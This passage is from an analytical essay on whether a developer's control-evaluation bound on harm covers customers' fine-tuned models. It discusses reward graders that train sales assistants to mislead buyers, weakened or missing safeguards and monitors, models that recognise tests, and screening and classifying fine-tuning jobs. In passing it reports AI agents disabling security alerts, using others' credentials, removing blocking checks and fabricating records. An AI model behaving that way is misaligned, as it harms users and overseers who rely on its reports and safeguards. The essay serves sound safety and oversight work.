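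## Customer objectives, tasks and safeguards that differ from the test

Customer C's model exceeded the bound because the customer's product had weaker safeguards than the test, so premise 3 failed. A customer can also give the model different tasks, or train it towards harms that the evaluators didn't count. None of these differences requires a more capable model. Even if nothing differs from the test, the bound limits only the harm rate per task, so total harm can grow with use.

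### Rewards for harms that nobody scored

Suppose a retailer uses reinforcement fine-tuning to train a sales assistant, with a grader that gives 1 point for a sale and 0 otherwise. Honest answers about the warranty lead to a sale 20 percent of the time, and answers that hide its exclusions do so 30 percent of the time. Training will therefore tend to teach the assistant to mislead buyers, although the retailer never asked for that.

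If the developer's control evaluation measured only leaks of sensitive data, the assistant could stay within a 2 percent bound and still mislead half of its buyers.

Developers have some reason to leave such harms out, because they usually worry most about disasters. OpenAI's governance framework lists the main risks as cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework focuses on single incidents that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A sales assistant that costs 10,000 buyers $200 each does $2 million of harm, a five-hundredth of the $1 billion threshold.

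OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also counts it as loss of control if a model, acting on its own, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The list omits fraud, the closest crime to misleading a buyer, although the manipulation category might cover large-scale deception. A red team that took its definition of harm from the framework, which isn't itself a control evaluation, would probably not look for dishonest sales talk.

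A retailer that wants to cheat its buyers could deliberately train the same assistant by rewarding false claims directly. The harm to buyers may be identical, but the remedies differ. The dishonest retailer will hide its purpose and keep training until the assistant is deceptive enough, so the developer has to catch it, for instance by screening customers' training jobs. The honest retailer may notice only that sales have gone up, and would probably fix the grader if someone pointed out the problem.

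The retailer could, for example, have a second model check the answers and subtract half a point for each misleading one it catches. If the checker catches 40 percent of them, the average score for a misleading answer falls from 0.30 to 0.10 (0.30 − 0.40 × 0.5). An honest answer scores 0.20, so training then favours honesty. If the checker catches only 10 percent, a misleading answer still averages 0.25 and training continues to favour it, so a well-meaning retailer can add a check and still end up with a dishonest assistant.

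### Tasks that the test left out

A hospital might fine-tune a model to write discharge summaries for patients' own doctors, and a hostile model could leave out a drug allergy. If the evaluators had tested the model on programming tasks, they could often have run the code to see whether it worked. But a reviewer who reads only the summary cannot notice a missing allergy, and it may not be discovered until someone prescribes the drug. The safeguards may therefore stop a smaller share of harm in the hospital than they did in the test.

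A customer's deployment can differ from the test in ways that lower the risk as well as raise it. A model that processes a bank's payments can move money, which it may not have been able to do in the test. But the bank probably already requires a second person to approve large transfers, so a hostile model might succeed less often there. The developer can't tell from its own test which effect is larger.

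Even if the test included the customer's kind of task, its result may be an average over several kinds. Suppose 80 percent of the test tasks were short programming jobs, where the red team's worst policy had a harm rate of 1 percent, and the other 20 percent were summaries of long records, where the policy's harm rate was 6 percent. The average is 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 6, or 2 percent. A hospital that uses the model only for such summaries would face a 6 percent harm rate from the same policy under the same safeguards.

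The developer could guard against this by reporting the highest rate for any kind of task instead of the average. The red team would then have to search for the worst policy separately for each kind, since the policy that does the most harm on average may not be the worst one for summaries.

Much of what developers learn about their models comes from tasks that resemble the developers' own work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. OpenAI monitors its models' behavior in its employees' work, but warns in a post on measuring alignment that this work reflects its researchers' habits and that the findings may not generalize to other settings.

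Real work also leads to failures that testers might not think of. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. A hospital could have a similar failure if staff asked a model to stop sending reminders and it also switched off warnings about drug interactions. A red team could cause that harm deliberately, but only in a test where the model has access to such warnings.

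### Behaviour in tests and in production

A model may also behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is in one. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen, rather than about the task itself. It found that metagaming increased during some of the reinforcement learning for o3 and later models. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results.

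In a recent OpenAI study, models that did a lot of metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, although one would expect models to behave better when they know they are being tested. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though their rates didn't match those in production. OpenAI's experiments suggest that part of the gap depends on what the model thinks the test is for.

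This finding is only mildly reassuring for customers, because it concerns one kind of behaviour and a customer's training could change that behaviour. It also matters less for a control evaluation, where the red team's model tries to cause harm whether or not it recognises the test. Evaluators still need realistic tasks, because a hostile model may have more opportunities in real work than in a simplified version.

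Simple tests leave out some features of real work, such as long conversations. Anthropic argued in a November paper that single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

Developers can make tests more realistic by replaying real work. OpenAI removes identifying details from users' conversations and has another model continue from the same point, while a separate language model imitates the responses of any tools. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* compared such a simulation with a test made of deliberately difficult prompts. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 categories of behaviour whose rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5 in production. The difficult prompts did so for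 7, which is about as good as chance. The gap is large, though 13 categories is a small sample.

These forecasts describe what a model ordinarily does, so they aren't worst-case bounds. But a red team could bring the test much closer to the work of a hospital or a bank by running its attack policies on replayed conversations from that customer. OpenAI notes that inconsistencies in the imitated tools can still reveal that the task isn't real, and a new customer has no past conversations to replay.

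### Safeguards that change with the setting

Safeguards can differ greatly even within one company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages of a model's life. The table is based on the summary in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The classifiers in the table are programs that detect dangerous requests or actions.

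| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computing environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees' ordinary work, with access to the internet, Slack and OpenAI's source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Outside users' work | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. So OpenAI doesn't assume that a model safe enough in research is also safe enough for its employees to use, even if the weights haven't changed. Moving the model into a customer's product changes the setting again, but there is no separate stage for that.

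OpenAI relies more on alignment as a model gets closer to outside users, but alignment is the protection that customer fine-tuning can most easily weaken. A control evaluation of the release stage would test whether the other protections are enough without alignment.

The harm a model does also depends on how long it takes to stop it. In September, a research model at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the work until 2.5 hours after that. OpenAI now has a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If a bank's agent made ten harmful payments a minute, a 35-second delay would let through about six more, and a 2.5-hour delay 1,500. OpenAI built the system for its own research jobs, so a bank running a downloaded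 model would need its own.

#### Missing and weakened safeguards

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* separates safeguards in the model, such as training it to refuse, from those in its deployment, such as monitoring and access control. A customer who downloads a model gets only the safeguards in the model. OpenAI monitors all tool use by outside users of GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour, which it says takes significant compute. A company that runs its own tuned copy of gpt-oss-120b would have to pay for similar monitoring itself.

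Someone can also copy a model's abilities outside the tested safeguards without downloading its weights. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes how a person can train a second model on the first model's answers and then run it without comparable protections. Even harmless answers about programming may teach the second model skills that are useful in cyberattacks. The second model isn't a fine-tuned version of the first, so a bound for the first wouldn't apply to it.

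When a tuned model runs on the developer's own servers, the monitoring may remain in place but work less well. A model that writes out its plans while reasoning is easier to monitor than one that doesn't, and OpenAI tests for this before release. A customer who trains the model to reason more briefly, perhaps to save money, could accidentally make it harder to monitor. If this raised the share of completed harmful tasks that got past the safeguards from 5 to 10 percent, the harm rate would be the same as Customer C's, even though this customer had not changed the safeguards.

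The safeguards may also have been lighter from the start. OpenAI adapts them to each model's capabilities, operating environment and level of risk, and customers mostly tune small or old models. If those models have lighter safeguards than the strongest model, a bound measured with the strongest model's safeguards doesn't apply to them.

#### Trusted models that customers tune

The small trusted model that reviews a stronger model's work can also be a model that customers can fine-tune. The evaluators assumed it wasn't hostile, so no red team tried to make it cause harm. If a customer fine-tunes it and builds it into a product, there is no worst-case bound on the harm that product could cause.

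The bound for the stronger model might still cover a small model that a customer has fine-tuned. If the red team used a much more capable model against the same safeguards and got harm past them in only 2 percent of runs, the small tuned model would probably do no better. But those safeguards included the small model in its original form, so the comparison holds only if the original is still doing the reviewing.

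A customer may instead tune the reviewer, which can raise the harm rate without making either model more capable or the reviewer hostile. Suppose the reviewer catches 95 percent of completed harmful tasks but raises many false alarms, and staff complain. The customer trains it on 500 harmless files that it had wrongly flagged. It then raises fewer false alarms but catches only 80 percent of completed harmful tasks. If the untrusted model still completes 40 percent of the harmful tasks, the harm rate is 0.40 × 0.20, or 8 percent, which is four times the bound.

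### Many tasks and many models

A 2 percent bound on the rate of harmful outcomes allows 20 in 1,000 tasks and 20,000 in a million. A developer who accepts 20 may not accept 20,000, so any limit on total harm requires an estimate of how much customers will use the model.

The developer can do better than this if it can withdraw a hostile model as soon as the safeguards catch it causing harm. With safeguards that catch 95 percent of completed harmful tasks, an average of only about 0.05 tasks would get through before the first catch. This depends on central control, because if 2,700 operators each ran their own hostile model and withdrew only that one, an average of about 142 harmful tasks would get through in total.

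A large number of tuned models also makes it more likely that at least one of them exceeds the bound. If each of 2,700 models had an independent 0.1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be

1 − 0.999²⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.93,

or 93 percent. The count comes from *Safety Direction Adapter*, whose survey of the model-sharing site Hugging Face found about 2,700 models tagged as derived from just four small open-weight models. The 0.1 percent is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it.

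| Chance that a given model exceeds the bound | Expected number out of 2,700 | Chance of at least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.27 | 24% |
| 0.1% | 2.7 | 93% |
| 1% | 27 | Almost 100% |

Tuned models are probably not independent of one another, because they start from the same weights and their makers often use the same public datasets and training recipes. If the red team overlooked a damaging policy in the released weights, all of the tuned models could inherit it.

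In the extreme case, either all 2,700 models exceed the bound or none do, and the chance that any do is 0.1 percent. If the models instead fell into 27 groups of 100, and the models in each group shared a recipe and always exceeded the bound together, the chance would be about 2.7 percent. The expected number of models over the bound is 2.7 in every case. So a strong connection between the models makes it less likely that any exceed the bound, but many more do so when it happens.

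The survey's own tests suggest something between these extremes. *Safety Direction Adapter* compared several tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B with the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions. On a 100-point safety scale, one scored 14 points lower and another 6 points higher, so the models didn't all change in the same way. But a single small correction taken from Meta's version raised the safety score by about 8.5 points on average. If one correction can work across many tuned models, those models might also share a weakness. These scores measure responses to harmful requests, so they can't show how strongly the models' harm rates under safeguards would be correlated.

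### Giving the red team customers' tasks

The developer can respond by widening the test. It can ask hospitals, banks and retailers for typical tasks, add the harms that matter to them, and have the red team attack again with those customers' safeguards in place. This would fix much of what is wrong with premise 3 for customers like these.

Testing every combination of work and harm would also be expensive. By Kaur's arithmetic, supporting a claim that the harm rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no harm. Ten kinds of work and five kinds of harm would therefore require 150,000 trials. If a human reviewer spent five minutes on each, review alone would take 12,500 hours, or more than six years of full-time work, and would cover only one attack policy per combination. Reviewers would also need relevant expertise, since it may take a doctor to notice that a medical summary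 has left out something important.

A current outside assessment of OpenAI gives some idea of what careful testing requires, even without customers' tasks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo is one of four organizations in this first round, which focuses on training and internal use.

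Automation could reduce the work involved. OpenAI gives AI agents considerable computing power to look for misbehaviour in a model. The agents change the model's tasks and surroundings and adapt to its responses. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and making up replacement records without telling the user. Such agents could probably turn a few sample tasks from a hospital into thousands of variations, but someone would still have to check that they resembled hospital work.

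A wider definition of harm can also make the bound useless. Safeguards against data leaks don't stop a sales assistant from talking about warranties, so a red team could probably train one to mislead nearly every buyer about them. The worst-case bound for that harm would be close to 100 percent for every retailer's assistant, so it wouldn't help a retailer assess its own. A retailer would learn more by reading a random sample of its assistant's conversations and counting how often it misled people.

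## When a fine-tuned model needs a test of its own

A developer could find out whether its bound covers a fine-tuned model by repeating the control evaluation on that model. If an evaluation takes 500 runs per attack policy and a reviewer spends five minutes on each run, reviewing one policy takes about 42 hours, which is feasible for one model. But OpenAI's customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models by April 2024, and reviewing a single policy for 100,000 of them would take more than 2,000 people a year. Casper and colleagues say that trying every kind of tampering is computationally prohibitive, and they list evaluating thousands of models among the field's unsolved problems.

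The developer therefore needs a less laborious way to decide which fine-tuned models can keep the old bound. A good rule would let Customer A keep its 2 percent bound, because fine-tuning added no relevant skill to its model. It would require new tests for Customer B, whose model became more capable, and for Customer C, whose product has weaker safeguards.

### Compute thresholds

The simplest rule is based on how much computing the customer used for training. The European Union has such a rule, but uses it to assign legal duties. Its AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it. If the model is advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it and reduce the risks.

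Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

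The Commission argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This is close to the worry about premise 1, that a customer's fine-tuning may produce policies the red team could not build.

Cursor's share of the compute for Composer 2 is about three times the base model's, or nine times the threshold. At the 85 percent share reported for Composer 2.5, it would be 17 times the threshold.

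Most customers' jobs are nowhere near it. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, roughly two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For a model that uses 32 billion weights at a time, training on 100 million tokens therefore takes

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Customers who don't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it use a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ otherwise. The job above uses about 1/170,000 of the first figure and 1/1,700 of the second.

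A hundred million tokens is still a lot of text, roughly 75 million words. If a GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, training on that much text costs about $27. At the same rate, reaching the higher fixed threshold would cost about $4.6 million, more than four times the minimum budget OpenAI assumed for the adversary in its gpt-oss study.

Customer B could therefore have taught its model a dangerous skill for the price of a restaurant meal. An evaluator can't tell from the amount of compute whether the tokens came from invoices or from records of failed laboratory experiments, and can't learn anything from it about Customer C's safeguards. A model trained on tax law at Cursor's scale would cross the threshold but might be no better at harmful tasks. So the threshold gives the right answer for Customer A, the wrong one for Customer C, and the wrong one for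 Customer B unless B trained on an enormous scale.

The European Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. It chose compute partly because companies can estimate it fairly easily, and it expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* likewise treats the one-third threshold as a rule of thumb and significant change as the core test. In principle, a small fine-tuning job that significantly changes the model could therefore still make the customer its provider.

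A developer could use the same idea but compare the customer's training with the red team's instead of the base model's. If the red team trained on 5 million tokens of public text and a customer trained on 100 million tokens of private records, the developer would need to recheck premise 1, even though both jobs are tiny by the EU's standard.

The one-third criterion doesn't seem to have changed in 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states it, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), which covers the year's amendments to the Act, mentions no revision. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to April and July 2026, but this is probably an error, since Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* dates the draft to April 2025 and the final version to 18 July 2025. Enforcement has changed, because the Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI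 providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later.

### Capability checks

A developer can also use a capability check to measure what the model learned, testing the tuned model on the skills that harmful tasks require. The developer keeps the old bound only if the scores stay within a margin set beforehand. The check needs no safeguards or human reviewers, so it costs much less than a control evaluation.

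No published standard seems to exist for setting the margin, but the developer can work backwards from the harm rate it will tolerate. The red team's worst policy completed 40 percent of the harmful tasks, and the safeguards failed to stop 5 percent of those. If the developer can tolerate a harm rate of 2.5 percent, a tuned model may complete up to 0.025 ÷ 0.05, or 50 percent, of the tasks, so the margin is 10 percentage points. Customer A's model is within the margin, but Customer B's, at 70 percent, exceeds it. Setting the margin in advance matters because a developer that already knows the scores may be tempted to widen it for an important customer.

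#### What to compare

The bound came from the red team's model, so the developer should compare the tuned model with that model. The tuned model needs the same elicitation, or it may look weaker than it is.

Comparing each new version with the previous one would also be a mistake. If a customer retrains its model four times and the model's score rises 5 points each time, the total gain is 20 points, although no single step exceeded the margin.

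Refusal tests are a poor substitute for capability checks. *SafeTune* (2026), a paper on auditing and repairing fine-tuned models, describes tuned models that refuse less often than the originals and warns against treating this as evidence of new hazardous knowledge. A developer who relied on refusals might reject Customer A's model, which learned nothing dangerous, and approve Customer B's only because it still refuses.

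#### How a margin fails

Random error can use up most of a margin. If the developer tests each model on 200 separate tasks and both complete about 40 percent, the difference between them is uncertain by about 10 points either way. A tuned model that showed no improvement would then only just pass a test with a 10-point margin. With 1,000 tasks each, the uncertainty falls to about 4 points, so the developer could accept a measured gain of up to about 6 points.

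Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite research in which minor changes to the test settings, such as how randomly the model chose its words, substantially affected safety scores. Capability scores may vary less, but the developer should still test both models under the same settings.

When harmful tasks take too long to run in full, the developer can test each stage separately. In the three-stage version of Customer B's case, the original model passed the stages with probabilities of 90, 80 and 56 percent. If only the last stage improves, its probability can rise to about 69 percent before the model completes half of the tasks. If training instead raises the three probabilities to 95, 88 and 65 percent, the model completes about 54 percent of the tasks, for a harm rate of 2.7 percent, even though the last stage is still below 69 percent. The developer therefore has to limit the product of the three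 probabilities. The accuracy of this calculation depends on how well the stages reflect where the tasks usually fail.

Even a perfect capability check would wrongly let Customer C keep the bound, because only its safeguards differ from the test. The check would also wrongly let a model keep the bound if it misbehaves in a way reviewers don't expect. The developer therefore also has to confirm that the safeguards are the ones it tested and that they still work about as well on the tuned model.

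### Screening training jobs

A developer that hosts fine-tuning can inspect each training job before the customer uses the model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an AI agent that can inspect the training data, query both the original and the fine-tuned model, and assign a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent audited eight malicious fine-tunes and five harmless ones, 20 times each.

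With all of its tools, the agent detected the malicious fine-tunes in 56.2 percent of audits at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Allowing a 5 percent rate raised detection only to 60.1 percent. With only the training data, the agent detected 23.1 percent at the 1 percent rate.

The false-alarm rate is the less reliable number. It comes from 100 audits of the same five harmless models, so 1 percent is a single audit, and thousands of varied customers could produce a very different rate. Egler and colleagues also say the agent still has difficulty classifying harmless fine-tuning that accidentally weakens a model's safety slightly.

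Suppose the rates hold and 10 of 10,000 training jobs are malicious. The agent would detect about 6 of them, miss about 4, and flag about 100 harmless jobs. Roughly 1 flagged job in 19 would be malicious. Human reviewers could handle that many flags, but several malicious customers would still get their models.

The agent looks for malicious training, which is only loosely related to whether the bound still holds. It might flag Customer A's bad data, although the bound already covers Customer A. Customer B's records are genuine, so the agent has nothing malicious to find. Customer C's problem lies outside the training job. Screening helps most against customers who set out to cause harm. It reduces how many get through, but those who do can still exceed the bound.

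A developer could have a similar agent look for dangerous skills instead. It might approve a fine-tuning job on payroll forms but send one on laboratory protocols for a capability check. Egler and colleagues didn't test this, and all of their examples used supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the agent would also have to judge what the customer's grader rewards.

### Limits on what customers may train

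Premise 1 is easier to defend if the developer restricts customers to training that its own red team can match. For example, it could allow only supervised fine-tuning, with adapters up to a certain size and at most 5 million tokens of data. The red team could then train up to the same limits and focus on finding the worst model they allow.

The token limit has to apply to the total across all of a model's fine-tuning jobs. If each job can continue from the last, a customer can reach 100 million tokens with 20 jobs of 5 million each.

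Such limits change nothing for Customer A. A strict limit might keep Customer B's model from learning the dangerous skill, but it might also keep it from learning the legitimate skill that B is paying for. The developer could allow B a larger training job, provided that someone tests the resulting model. Limits on training don't help with Customer C, but the developer could require every tuned model to run behind the tested safeguards.

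All such limits depend on the developer's control over the weights. The strictest is to close the fine-tuning service, as OpenAI is doing, but customers can then tune an open-weight model instead. A developer also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, as Casper and colleagues illustrate with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

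Licences don't fill the gap. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It found that 61.4 percent had permissive open-source licences, which leave little legal room to restrict use, and only 21.2 percent had an acceptable use policy. Even an enforceable policy helps little if the developer can't see what customers are doing.

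A developer that plans to release its weights can first offer hosted fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues note that the developer would typically leave customers' data unrestricted at this stage to see more realistic misuse. It could also test a sample of the tuned models while it can still withdraw them. The sample may be unrepresentative, though, because people who want to hide their fine-tuning can wait until they can download the weights.

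### Safety claims for one checkpoint

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* proposes a safety card whose claims apply "only to this specific release and checkpoint". Anyone who fine-tunes the model should run at least a spot check of key safety scenarios, even after a minor change, and mark which of the original claims still hold. The card is meant for open-weight models, but a developer could attach the same condition to a control result for a model it hosts.

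Under this rule, all three customers lose the bound until someone tests their models. That is right for Customers B and C but needlessly strict for Customer A. The advantage is that nobody has to predict the effect of training, so a small job with a surprising result isn't missed.

The main objection is that mandatory disclosures can burden companies and crowd out more useful information. The paper concedes this, but replies that model card readers are technically skilled, unlike the consumers who get privacy notices, and that the template should stay reasonably short. Another objection is that companies tend to describe their own models favourably, which outside audits could partly correct. Current practice could be improved. Nearly all of the 500 models had a card, but a quarter of the cards had no safety-specific fields, and many safety sections contained only general warnings.

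The card would be more useful if it stated the conditions behind a control result's bound. *Safety Direction Adapter* observes that organizations often have to decide whether to deploy, block or repair a tuned model without complete information about how its maker trained it. A developer could write, for example, that the harm rate was 2 percent, that the red team trained adapters on up to 5 million tokens of public text, that the safeguards missed 5 percent of completed harmful tasks, and that the test tasks were programming jobs.

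Customer B could then see that its 100 million tokens of private records went well beyond the red team's training, and Customer C that its product lacked the tested safeguards. If Customer A had run a small programming job behind the same safeguards, it could reasonably keep relying on the bound.

### Testing by class of customer

The developer can test some tuned models rather than all or none. It can group customers by what might break the bound: whether their data is relevant to harmful tasks, how much they train and by what method, and which tasks and safeguards their products have.

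For each risky class, the red team builds a stand-in for customers' models by training the model on similar data, up to the largest job the class allows. The team then makes the stand-in as harmful as possible and tests it behind that class's safeguards. If the stand-in is at least as harmful as any customer's model in the class, one evaluation covers them all.

The table gives an invented example with 10,000 customers, again assuming 42 hours of review for each model tested on one attack policy.

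| Class | Customers | What the developer does | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small jobs on ordinary office data, same tasks and safeguards as in the test | 9,400 | Keeps the original bound | None |
| Large jobs on data that seems unrelated to harm | 500 | Runs an automated capability check on each model | None |
| Four groups with similar harm-relevant data | 80 | Tests one stand-in per group | About 170 hours |
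| Unique harm-relevant data or unfamiliar safeguards | 20 | Tests each model | About 830 hours |

The total is about 1,000 hours, or half a year's work for one person. Testing all 10,000 models would take more than 400,000 hours. The time saved depends on how many customers need individual tests. If 1,000 needed them, those tests alone would take about 42,000 hours.

Customer A belongs in the first class. Customer B belongs in the third if other companies hold similar records, and otherwise in the last. Customer C needs its own test unless many customers use the same product, in which case one test of that product's safeguards could cover them all.

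The red team's stand-in may be less capable than customers' models, because the red team may have worse fine-tuning data. The developer can check this by running capability tests on a random sample of customers' models from each class. If any clearly outperforms the stand-in, the red team needs better data or that customer's model needs its own test.

Customers may also end up in the wrong class, by accident or because they want to avoid a test. A developer that hosts the training can check a customer's description against the uploaded files. A company that downloads the weights would have to classify itself and pay for its own evaluation. The EU's provider rules will rarely require this, because most fine-tuning jobs are far below the threshold.

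A customer's class can also change. If Customer A later adds laboratory records to its training data or connects its invoice-sorter to the company's bank account, the developer has to reclassify Customer A.
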